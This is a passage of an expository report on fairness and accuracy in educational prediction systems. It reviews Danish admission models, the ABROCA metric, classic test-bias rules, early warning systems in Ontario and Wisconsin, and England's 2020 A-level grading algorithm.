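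Danish applicants list up to eight programs in order of preference, each a subject at a specific institution. A central system offers each applicant a place at the highest program on their list that they qualify for. Programs admit applicants in two ways. In Quota 1, they rank all applicants by high school grade average. In Quota 2, staff rank the applicants who ask for an individual assessment, using material such as essays, CVs, work experience and admission tests. A poor assessment does not hurt an applicant's chances in Quota 1.

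Nielsen and colleagues trained their models on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on 47,404 students from 2017. Programs admitted 81% of the 2017 students by grades and 19% through human assessment. The outcome was whether students completed the program that admitted them, and 68% of the 2017 group did.

### How well the models predicted completion

The researchers compared four kinds of model. Logistic regression is the simplest, and gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees. The other two, an LSTM and a transformer, are neural networks that process a student's grades as a sequence. The main versions used the student's middle and high school grades and the program the student entered, but not sex, origin or family background.

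The AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random graduate above a random dropout. It was 64.4% for a logistic regression that used only the grade average and the program. The regression reached 68.5% with detailed grades, and the transformer reached 69.6%. The first version of *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, from November 2024, credited "advanced sequential AI models" with the improvement over current practice. The 2025 version attributes most of the improvement to using any machine learning model at all.

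Adding data on students' sex, age and origin and their parents' income, wealth and education raised the logistic regression's AUC only from 68.50% to 68.54%, so that model was almost as accurate without them. The highest AUC, 70.5%, came from a transformer that also used the list of programs each student had applied to. But if a college used these lists to score applicants, they would have a reason to misstate their preferences, which they do not have under the current Danish system.

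Denmark recently decided to cut university intake by about 10%. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a cut by removing the lowest-ranked tenth of the 2017 students in each program, a total of 4,025 people. The table shows how many of the removed students had completed the program, so a lower figure means a better ranking.

| Ranking | Admitted by grades | Admitted through human assessment | All removed students |
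|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking | 55.4% | 64.5% | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 45.6% | 58.0% | 47.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 45.2% | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| LSTM | 44.9% | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| Transformer | 42.2% | 54.8% | 43.9% |

The logistic regression would have kept 377 more eventual graduates than the current rankings, and the transformer would have kept 513 more. The models also did better among students whom staff had assessed, even though staff had seen essays and CVs that the models lacked. The transformer would still have turned away 1,768 people who went on to graduate.

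Nielsen and colleagues estimate that the logistic regression's advantage is worth $86 million a year in extra tax revenue. They calculate this by comparing each additional graduate with a person who has no higher education, although a student rejected by one program might graduate from another.

### ABROCA, step by step

The researchers compared groups using ABROCA, the absolute between-ROC area. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) introduced this measure for models that predict student outcomes.

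To calculate a group's AUC, the area under its ROC curve, the auditor sorts the group's students by score, sets a cutoff above the highest score, and lowers it one student at a time. At each step, the auditor plots the true positive rate (the share of the group's eventual graduates who are above the cutoff) against the false positive rate (the share of its eventual dropouts who are above it). The resulting line is the ROC curve, which moves up for each graduate and right for each dropout.

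The auditor then draws the other group's curve on the same chart and measures the area between the two:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

ROC_A(x) is group A's true positive rate at the cutoff where its false positive rate is x. The vertical bars make every gap count as positive, whichever group has the higher true positive rate. Suppose each group has four students, and a model ranks them as follows.

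| Position within the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Completed | Dropped out |
| Second | Dropped out | Completed |
| Third | Dropped out | Completed |
| Lowest score | Completed | Dropped out |

Group A's curve rises to 0.5 immediately and stays there until the false positive rate reaches 1. Group B's curve stays at 0 until the false positive rate reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. The curves are 0.5 apart throughout, so ABROCA is 0.5. Both groups have an AUC of 50%, so an auditor who compared only the AUCs would find no difference. Real values are much smaller. Gardner and colleagues tested five models on 44 online courses, and the average ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035.

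ABROCA cannot detect a uniform penalty on one group, like the one on non-European names at St George's, because each curve depends only on the order of students within their own group. If a college subtracted 15 points from the score of every applicant in group B, that order would not change and neither would ABROCA.

### Equal accuracy and unequal error rates

Nielsen and colleagues compared men with women, students of Danish origin with first- and second-generation immigrants, and students above and below the median for their parents' income, wealth and education. The models and the existing rankings were about equally fair as measured by ABROCA. The LSTM did somewhat better than the existing rankings, especially among students admitted through human assessment.

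This result supports only the conclusion that replacing the current rankings with a model would probably not make predictions much less accurate for one group relative to another. Even that is uncertain, because chance inflates ABROCA in small samples. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2024) simulated a model that was equally accurate for two groups. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test data, more than twice the highest average in the online courses, and 0.03 with 1,000 students. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome was rare.

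The Danish rankings compare students only within a program, so Nielsen and colleagues calculated ABROCA for each program and averaged the results, giving larger programs more weight. The 2017 data cover 842 programs with an average of 56 students, of whom about six had an immigrant background. Averaging does not remove the inflation caused by such small samples, because ABROCA can't fall below zero, so errors in one program never cancel those in another. If chance accounts for most of each value, rankings that differ in fairness will look alike. The LSTM's advantage is also hard to interpret, since it was clearest among students admitted through human assessment, who averaged only about 11 per program.

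A permutation test can show how much of an ABROCA value is due to chance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students have learned, shuffles the group labels among students 200 times and recalculates ABROCA each time. If many of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the original is weak evidence of bias. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) also proposes a significance test for ABROCA. Nielsen and colleagues give standard errors, which describe how much the estimates vary but do not correct the inflation.

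The researchers also tested the models, but not the existing rankings, on three other criteria. The models appeared to be calibrated. Among students with similar predicted chances of completing, completion rates did not differ significantly between groups. This suggests that the predictions are not far too low for any of these groups, but it does not rule out smaller errors. The test divided students into fifths by predicted chance. If immigrants were spread evenly across the fifths, each had about 1,000, and the test would miss a true 4-point gap in any one fifth about half the time.

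Average predictions and error rates, by contrast, differed between groups for nearly every model and trait. The differences mostly went against historically disadvantaged groups, except that men did worse than women. If programs applied one cutoff to everyone, they would turn away a larger share of the eventual graduates in some groups than in others. Calibrated predictions usually have this effect when groups complete their degrees at different rates, so the finding does not show that the models had a correctable flaw.

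None of these tests shows whether a model would treat disadvantaged students better or worse than the current system does. Nielsen and colleagues say they could not apply the three criteria to existing rankings because those rankings contain no predicted chances. But the simulated cut divides every ranking into students to keep and students to remove, so they could have counted how many graduates from each group each ranking would remove. They report this count only for all groups combined.

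### Cleary's rule and Thorndike's rival

Cleary's study of the SAT in the 1960s used a formal definition of bias, under which a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for members of a group (Cleary, 1966, *Test Bias*). She published the definition in a journal in 1968.

Suppose a college has equal numbers of men and women at every test score and uses one formula to predict their first-year grades:

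| Test score | Predicted grade for everyone | Men's average grade | Women's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 1400 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The formula underpredicts women's grades by 0.1 at both scores, so by Cleary's rule it is biased against them. If the college wants students who will average 3.0, the formula sets a cutoff of 1300. But women average 3.0 with a score of 1250, while men need 1350. The remedy under Cleary's rule is to predict each group's results separately and admit the applicants with the highest predictions.

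Robert Thorndike proposed in 1971 that a college should instead admit each group at a rate proportional to the share of its members who would succeed. If half of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their admission rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In this report's terms, the admission rate divided by the base rate should be the same for each group.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole worked out what the rules require when 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. In her example, 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed, and one formula predicts equally well for both groups. The table also includes her own equal opportunity rule, which requires equal true positive rates. The last two columns are calculated from her figures.

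| Rule | Minority admission rate | Majority admission rate | Minority chance of success at the cutoff | Majority chance of success at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 4.5% | 23.9% | 66% | 66% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% | 53% | 67% |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% | 50% | 68% |

Under Cleary's rule, the college requires the same predicted result from everyone but admits the minority group at less than a fifth of the majority's rate. Thorndike's rule gives the groups places in proportion to their successes, but the college has to accept some minority applicants with a 53% chance of success while rejecting majority applicants with a 66% chance.

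The rules disagree because the test predicts imperfectly. When one formula fits both groups and their scores are equally spread out, the gaps between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, are related as follows:

gap in later results = correlation between test and results × gap in test scores

In Cole's example, the correlation between test scores and later results is 0.5, so a gap of one standard deviation between the groups on the test corresponds to a gap of only half a standard deviation in later results. A single cutoff on the test therefore separates the groups more sharply than their later results would. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that the rules agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do equally well later.

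Cleary's rule can especially disadvantage a group whose results the test predicts poorly, because the predictions for its members cluster around the group's average and few reach a high cutoff. In another of Cole's examples, the rule admits nobody from the minority group, although 15.9% of that group's applicants would succeed.

The calibration test in the Danish study is a modern version of Cleary's rule that uses completion instead of grades. The models could do well on this test and still fail Thorndike's rule, because their predictions are far from perfect.

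### When results exist only for admitted students

Checking either rule requires knowing who would have succeeded, so selective labels can create a difference between groups or hide one. Suppose 100 applicants from each of groups A and B have the same grade average. Applicants have an 80% chance of completing the degree if their essay is strong and a 40% chance if it is weak. The auditor's records do not include the essays.

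The college admits all of group A, half of whom wrote strong essays, and 60% of them complete. It is stricter with group B and admits only 50 applicants. The table shows two possibilities for that group.

| Group B's applicants | Whom the college admits | Would complete, all applicants | Completed, admitted students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong essays, 50 weak | The 50 with strong essays | 60% | 80% |
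| 25 strong essays, 75 weak | All 25 with strong essays and 25 others | 50% | 60% |

If the groups wrote equally good essays, selection creates a 20-point difference that does not exist among applicants, and an auditor following Cleary would conclude that grades underpredict group B's success. If group B had fewer strong essays, selection hides a real 10-point difference, and the grades look unbiased.

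The Danish records may contain a real case of the same kind. Students admitted through human assessment had a lower average grade than those admitted by grades (5.8 vs. 7.6), but a higher completion rate (74% vs. 67%). A formula based on grades alone would probably underpredict completion for the assessed students. But these students had chosen to apply for an assessment, and staff had picked them for qualities besides grades, so the figures do not show that low grades mean less for applicants in general. The two routes also admit students to different mixes of programs.

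To deal with selective labels, Nielsen and colleagues ask only which admitted students a smaller intake would leave out, not who should get in from the whole pool of applicants. They know the results of all the admitted students and their places in the existing rankings, so they can compare a cut based on a model with one based on grades or human assessment. They acknowledge that the results don't cover applicants whom no program admitted. Accuracy and fairness could both change if programs used a model to choose among everyone who applied.

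The current ranking may also look weaker in this comparison than it would among all applicants, because Quota 1 programs had already rejected applicants with low grade averages. The remaining students' averages differ less, so it is harder to use them to predict who will complete the program.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure disparities only among accepted people and uses a model to predict the missing outcomes for those rejected. These predictions are reliable only if rejected applicants resemble admitted ones with the same recorded data. If group B's essays were as good as group A's, a model trained on group B's admitted students would give the group's rejected applicants an 80% chance of completing, when the true figure is 40%.

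A more cautious method considers every possible result for the rejected applicants. In the same example, 40 of the 50 admitted students completed. The completion rate for all 100 applicants could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of the rejected applicants would have completed, to 90%, if all of them would have. This range includes the true rate of 60% but is too wide to be very informative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness.

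### Recent checks of admissions tests against college grades

Selection also complicates recent research on whether US colleges should require test scores. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) compared SAT and ACT scores with first-year grades at several highly selective colleges. The scores did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds, so by Cleary's rule the tests were not biased against them. On a common scale, college grades also rose four times as steeply with test scores as with high school grades.

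Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, for students who entered a large urban public system from 2010 to 2019. Their results contradict those from the elite colleges, and selection is one possible reason. If nearly everyone at an elite college had excellent high school grades, the college can't use those grades to tell its stronger students from its weaker ones, even if the grades would predict well among all applicants. A college should therefore check a test or model against its own students' results before relying on findings from elsewhere.

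### What completion leaves out

Even if results were available for every applicant, they could suffer from label bias. Thorndike warned that earlier work on test fairness had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of success. Suppose 70% of students in each of two groups would complete with the same teaching and support, but one group gets less help and only 60% of its members complete. A model that predicts 60% for that group satisfies Cleary's rule. If the college then ranks applicants by these predictions, its own failure to support the group will make it harder for the group's applicants to get in.

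Completion is probably a better measure of success in Denmark than in many countries, because students pay no tuition and generally receive state support, so fewer should drop out for lack of money. But the study counts only completion of the program that admitted the student, so someone who leaves economics and graduates in law counts as a failure. If students from some groups switch more often, the models will rank those groups lower. The registers also record later enrollments and degrees, so an auditor could count a degree from any program as success and see whether the differences between groups shrink.

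## Early warning systems in Ontario and Wisconsin: error rates and who gets help

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, predicts completion to find out which of its own students need an adviser's attention, a different purpose from that of the Danish researchers. *This is not a data problem* (2024), an interview study at the college, describes its Early Alert System, which the college began using in the 2022–23 academic year. The system estimates every student's chance of success and sorts students into red, yellow and green groups. Advisers see a student's color but not the estimate. When asked about the model's accuracy, the data team would say only that it was "more than half".

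*Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines* (McConvey, Das and colleagues, 2026) audits the version that scores new students. The researchers rebuilt it from the college's design documents and 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019. Like the college, they trained one model on domestic students and another on international students, with age and gender among the inputs. They counted students as successful if they completed their program within the time allowed. By this measure, 67% of domestic students succeeded (73% of women and 59% of men), compared with 85% of international students (89% of women and 82% of men).

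The researchers then tested the models on 15,461 students from the end of the period. The table gives the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR) and F1, a summary of accuracy.

| Group | FPR, domestic | FPR, international | FNR, domestic | FNR, international | F1, domestic | F1, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Men | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
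| Aged 18 or under | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Aged 19 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Aged 21 to 25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Aged 26 to 30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Aged 31 to 35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Aged 36 to 40 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Aged 41 to 50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

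### What a false positive means here

A false positive is a wrong prediction of whichever outcome the auditor calls positive. Many readers would expect "positive" in an early warning system to mean a warning, as a positive medical test indicates disease. Under that definition, the model gives false positives for 32% of the domestic women who finish and 23% of the domestic men who do.

In this audit, however, the positive outcome is success. A false positive is a student whom the model expects to finish but who doesn't, so the model misses 32% of the domestic women who will not finish and 23% of the men. The F1 scores confirm this. The formula is:

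F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Of every 100 domestic women, 73 finish. If finishing is the positive class, the model has 65.7 true positives, 8.6 false positives and 7.3 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 0.89, matching the published figure. If not finishing were the positive class, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.65.

The next table applies the published rates to 100 domestic students of each sex.

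| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Do not finish | 27 | 41 |
| Do not finish, and the model misses them | 9 | 9 |
| Do not finish, and the model identifies them | 18 | 32 |
| Finish | 73 | 59 |
| Finish, but the model predicts they will not | 7 | 10 |

The model misses about 9 students of each sex. The miss rates differ because those 9 are a third of the women who won't finish but less than a quarter of the men who won't. A college planning how many extra students its advisers should look for would use the counts. The rate matters more to a woman who is going to drop out, because it is her chance of being overlooked.

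The same is true of age. The F1 scores imply that about 83% of domestic students aged 36 to 40 finish, compared with about 55% of those aged 19 or 20. The model misses 61% of the older students who will not finish and 20% of the younger ones, but the missed students make up about 10 in every 100 older students and 9 in every 100 younger ones.

### Checking the audit's conclusions against its figures

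McConvey and colleagues conclude that the model disproportionately flags younger, male and international students and misses older students and women at comparable risk. The table supports this for age and gender. But they confuse the point in their discussion by citing the false positive rate above 0.60 at ages 36 to 40 as a sign that the model uses age as a proxy for risk. A rate that high means the model underestimated older students' risk.

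The conclusion about international students is weaker. By the published rates, the model predicts failure for less than a fifth of them and about a third of domestic students. It also wrongly flags a smaller share of the international students who finish (5% of women and 8% of men) than of the domestic students who finish (10% of women and 17% of men). International students are flagged more often only among students who did not finish, where a higher rate means the model is better at finding them.

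The paper also contains arithmetic errors. It gives the difference between 74% and 63% as 10 points, when it is 11, and the ratio of the two models' accuracies as 1.08, when 91% divided by 82% is 1.11. The second error matters more because McConvey and colleagues compare this ratio with one of 1.12 for High Risk labels to argue that the labels widened the gap between domestic and international students. Correcting the ratio nearly eliminates that increase. The comparison is doubtful anyway, since accuracy covers all students and the label ratio covers only those who did not finish.

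The audit also reports that 94% of students aged 25 or under and 75% of those over 35 were in the High Risk group. These cannot be shares of all students, because only 23% of students were in that group. They are also hard to interpret as shares of the students who did not finish, because across all ages, 74% of the men who did not finish and 63% of the women were in the High Risk group.

### How fixed quotas changed the gaps

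The college ranks students by their predicted chance of success and labels the bottom 23% High Risk, the next 27% Medium Risk and the top 50% Low Risk. In the rebuilt system, the cutoffs between the tiers were predicted chances of about 39% and 80%.

A quota fixes how many students get each label, however many need help. McConvey and colleagues do not say whether the quotas apply to all students together or to each model separately, though the single pair of dividing lines suggests the former. Separate quotas would fit neither domestic nor international students, even if the models ranked everyone perfectly. About 33 of every 100 domestic students don't finish, so a High Risk group of 23 would leave out at least 10 of them. Among international students, only 15 of every 100 don't finish, so at least 8 of the 23 labeled High Risk would be false alarms.

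Among students who did not finish, 74% of the men and 63% of the women were in the High Risk group, a gap of 11 points. Before the quotas were applied, the model's yes-or-no predictions had identified 77% of the men and 68% of the women among domestic students who did not finish, a gap of 9 points. For international students who did not finish, the figures were 82% and 74%, a gap of 8 points.

The tiers probably widened the gap because they use a stricter cutoff. A model like this normally predicts failure when the chance of success is below 50%, but a student had to be below about 39% to be High Risk. Students between those cutoffs were placed in Medium Risk, which appears, based on the figures, to have excluded a larger share of the women who would not finish than of the men who would not. Most of the gap was already in the model's predictions, although McConvey and colleagues attribute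 it to the quotas instead. They estimate that about 300 more men a year get intensive help because of the gap, but they have no data on who received any.

Their criticism of the Medium Risk label is more convincing. A student with a 41% chance of finishing gets the same label as one with a 79% chance. A prediction near 50% gives little indication of whether the student will finish, yet advisers may read the label as a moderate need for help.

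The Brier score cited as evidence that this tier is poorly calibrated does not show that. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance and the result, where finishing counts as 1 and not finishing as 0. The score was 0.18 for Medium Risk and 0.04 for Low Risk. But if a model predicts a 70% chance for each student in a group and exactly 70% finish, the predictions are perfectly calibrated and the Brier score is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A score of 0.18 is therefore normal for predictions between 39% and 80%.

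### Incomplete records

The rebuilt model also treats missing data differently from the original. The college's software fills in missing values automatically, whereas McConvey and colleagues dropped variables with many gaps. Such choices can change the result of an audit. In *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education*, Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues (2021) predicted which students in a national US survey would earn a bachelor's degree. When they deleted every incomplete record, only 19 Black students remained in the test data, and the model predicted success for 79% of them and 83% of white students. When they filled in the missing values instead, the test data included 114 Black students, and the figures were 68% and 82%. The gap grew largely because the Black students with complete records had been more successful than the rest. Bhatti, Sandrock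 and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, used data on credit, income and criminal justice and also found the smallest gaps on average after deletion. A small gap after deletion may therefore mean only that the students with the greatest difficulties were left out of the audit.

### Two verdicts on Wisconsin's dropout warnings

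In 2012 Wisconsin introduced the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, to predict which middle school students would graduate from high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes a score from 0 to 100 for each student, based on attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results, demographics and the school attended. Students were high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. The moderate label therefore reflected uncertainty, much like Medium Risk at Centennial. When a new state exam widened the margins in 2016–17, more students were labeled moderate risk and fewer high or low risk.

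The news site The Markup reported in 2023 that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. The site also reported that an internal state analysis found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, judged the system's accuracy more favorably. They followed about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade and concluded that the system sorted them accurately. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labeled high risk.

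The two verdicts are based on similar numbers. If about 70% of students labeled high-risk graduate on time, the label is usually wrong as a prediction that they won't. But high-risk students were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to graduate on time, so the label is useful for deciding whom to look at first. At Centennial, about 21% of students labeled high-risk finished, so the label was wrong much less often, partly because failing to finish is more common there. In Wisconsin, only about 10% of students statewide fail to graduate on time.

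The findings on race are harder to reconcile. Perdomo and colleagues found that DEWS scores were too low for nearly everyone, especially white students. In groups where 80% of students graduated on time, scores were around 35 for white students and around 60 for non-white students. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached white students before non-white students with the same risk.

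Both findings can be true if the false alarm rates have different denominators. The example below uses Wisconsin's actual 2019–20 graduation rates for white and Black students and invented numbers of high-risk students.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 500 |
| Rated high risk but graduate on time | 42 | 325 |
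| Share of graduates who were rated high risk | 4% | 43% |
| Share of high-risk students who graduate | 70% | 65% |

The false alarm rate is 39 points higher for Black students when measured by the first share, the share of graduates who had been labeled high-risk, and 5 points lower when measured by the second. The 42-point gap best fits the results of Perdomo and colleagues if it is a gap in the first share.

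Whether that is a harm depends on how schools use the label. If it leads teachers to expect less of a student, the system burdened far more Black graduates than white ones. If it brings tutoring, those students got help they may not have needed, and the greater concern is the ranking described by Perdomo and colleagues, which gives non-white students lower priority for help.

### Did a high-risk label help students graduate?

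To estimate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the line between moderate and high risk. These students had almost the same predicted chance of graduating, so a jump in graduation rates at the line would probably be due to the label and any help that came with it.

Among 1,888 students within one point of the high-risk cutoff, a high-risk label is estimated to have raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The label may have helped considerably or not at all. The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, and students with much lower scores might respond differently.

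If help works, some students the system correctly identified as at risk will graduate and be counted as false alarms. But even a 12-point effect would explain only a small part of the nearly 70% of high-risk students who graduated, unless help worked much better for students far below the line.

Randomized trials of similar systems have mostly been disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with an early warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports on a trial of technology-assisted advising at several US universities. Overall, the advising had no significant effect on graduation or on whether students stayed enrolled. At Georgia State University, the only one to run the program for six years, students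 who received the advising had a graduation rate 7 percentage points higher. That may show the value of a sustained effort, but one site's result is weaker evidence than the result of the whole trial.

Wisconsin withdrew the DEWS scores on October 12, 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction wrote to school districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. The letter did not mention race or accuracy. The state's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, but most of those students had been in eighth grade while DEWS was still running, so the rate is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawing the scores.

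### Would school-level information do as well?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on school and district information, such as size, spending, average test scores and local incomes. They selected the 11% of students with the lowest predictions from each model, the same share that DEWS rated high risk.

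Of the students chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen with school-level data alone. Each group has about 4,400 of the roughly 40,000 students in the test set. The group chosen with individual data therefore includes about 1,700 students who did not graduate on time, compared with about 1,400 in the other group.

By that count, individual data are clearly worth having, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference doesn't matter for graduation rates. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 points, helping either group produces about 220 more graduates, because few students in either group are already almost certain to graduate.

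The argument assumes that help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same number of percentage points. If help instead prevented one in eight dropouts, helping the students chosen by individual score would produce about 215 more graduates and helping those chosen by school about 175, so the individual scores would be useful. However, the students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that such students might respond better to help. The regression discontinuity estimates are too imprecise to show which group would benefit more.

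Choosing students by school instead of by individual data also changes who gets help. Men make up 63% of the group chosen with individual data but 52.5% of the group chosen by school. Targeting by school overlooks struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were outside the group chosen by school even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. But a school-level system needs much less personal data, and it can direct money to things that can't be assigned to individual students, such as smaller classes.

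School-level targeting works in Wisconsin because the state's districts are sharply divided by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of places like New York City. Centennial's models also relied heavily on program-level information, such as program length and credential type, which led McConvey and colleagues to question whether the college needed predictions for individual students.

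### Finding the students who would benefit

Both systems predict who will fail to finish, but an adviser needs to know whose chances would improve with help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write the difference in terms of two outcomes for each student. Y(0) is the result without help, Y(1) is the result with help, and X stands for what the school knows about the student:

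chance of success without help = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit of help = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

An early warning system tries to find students who are unlikely to graduate without help. To raise the graduation rate as much as possible with a limited budget, a school would choose the students whose chance of graduating would rise most with help, and these can be different students. A student who leaves for a job in another city may have a very low chance of finishing, and tutoring will not change it. Centennial counts even students who transfer to another institution as unsuccessful.

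*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) measured both quantities in trials with more than 53,000 community college students in New York City. Randomly chosen students received extra emails and text messages reminding them to renew their federal financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

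The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only some of the students. The best approach would have been to start with students whose likelihood of applying on their own was in the middle. Reminding half the students in this way would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Choosing the students most likely to apply would also have worked well, but choosing those least likely to apply would have done very poorly.

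The pattern makes sense if a reminder multiplies each student's odds of applying by the same amount. With a multiplier of 1.3, which roughly matches the 2017 result, a student's chance would rise from 10% to 12.6%, from 50% to 56.5%, or from 90% to 92.1%. The gain is largest in the middle, where students need only a little encouragement. The trial shows that a college can't assume the students at highest risk will benefit most, but it doesn't show that colleges should generally pass over them, because tutoring or money might work differently.

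A school can estimate students' risk from old records, but to estimate how much help benefits them, it needs to compare students who got help with students who did not. Old records can also distort the estimate of risk. Suppose mentoring raises the completion rate of scholarship students from 60% to 80%. A model trained on their records will rate them low risk, and if the college then moves the mentors elsewhere, the rate will fall back to 60%. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend predicting outcomes with and without help separately, instead of training on results that mix the two.

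There can also be good reasons to help the students at highest risk even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues note that many people think resources should go to those in greatest need. They ask institutions to state that goal openly and to measure how much it worsens overall results.

A system that selects the students who would benefit most from help is harder to audit. McConvey and colleagues could count the women the model missed who did not finish. Nobody can identify the women who would have finished with help but did not get it, because each student's record shows the outcome either with help or without it. An auditor can use a randomized trial to estimate the average benefit for women and for men, then check whether help went to the group that gained more. For smaller groups, even a large trial may not give a clear answer.

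## England's 2020 exam grading: group averages and individual results

The government cancelled England's 2020 A-level exams early in the pandemic, so nobody can know which grades students would have earned. A levels are subject exams that students usually take at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded, and many university places depend on them. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had exam boards calculate the 2020 grades with a statistical model. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) explained the method and reported no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Ofqual published it on August 13, the day students received their A-level grades, and abandoned the calculated grades four days later.

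### From a school's past results to a student's grade

Schools and colleges sent the exam boards a predicted grade for every student in each subject, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The predictions put 37.7% of A-level grades at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. The education secretary had asked for grades to follow a similar pattern to earlier years, so for most students the model used the ranking but not the teachers' predicted grade.

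For each school and subject, the boards first worked out what share of students had reached each grade or better over the previous three years. They then adjusted the shares for differences between past and present students in their results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. National data show how students with given GCSE results usually do in a subject, so the boards could calculate an expected share for each set of students:

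predicted share = past share + r × (expected share for 2020 students − expected share for past students)

Here r is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records in the past or present group, whichever is lower. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past students had earned an A*. Based on GCSE results, the expected share was 5.2% for those students and 6.5% for the 2020 students. With r at 0.89, the predicted share for 2020 was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%, which gave three A*s in a class of 35.

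Like the fixed risk tiers at Centennial College, these shares limited how many students could get each result. The boards worked down the teachers' ranking and gave a student a grade if

(position in the ranking − 0.5) ÷ class size ≤ predicted share for that grade or better

Finally, they gave each student a notional mark based on that position and shifted the grade boundaries nationally to match each subject's results to a national prediction.

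### A class of 20 with one exceptional student

Suppose a school entered 60 students for a subject over three years, and none earned an A*. Its 2020 class of 20 resembles the earlier ones, except that one student whose GCSE results were in the fifth tenth nationally is replaced by one in the top tenth. In Ofqual's example data, 36.1% of students in the top tenth earn an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth. In a class of 20, replacing that one student raises the predicted share of A*s by 1.8 percentage points.

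| Grade | Past students | Past share with this grade or better | Predicted share, 2020 | Students given this grade, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 6 | 10% | 13.6% | 3 |
| B | 18 | 40% | 43.4% | 6 |
| C | 21 | 75% | 77.0% | 6 |
| D | 12 | 95% | 95.7% | 4 |
| E | 2 | 98.3% | 98.4% | 1 |
| U | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

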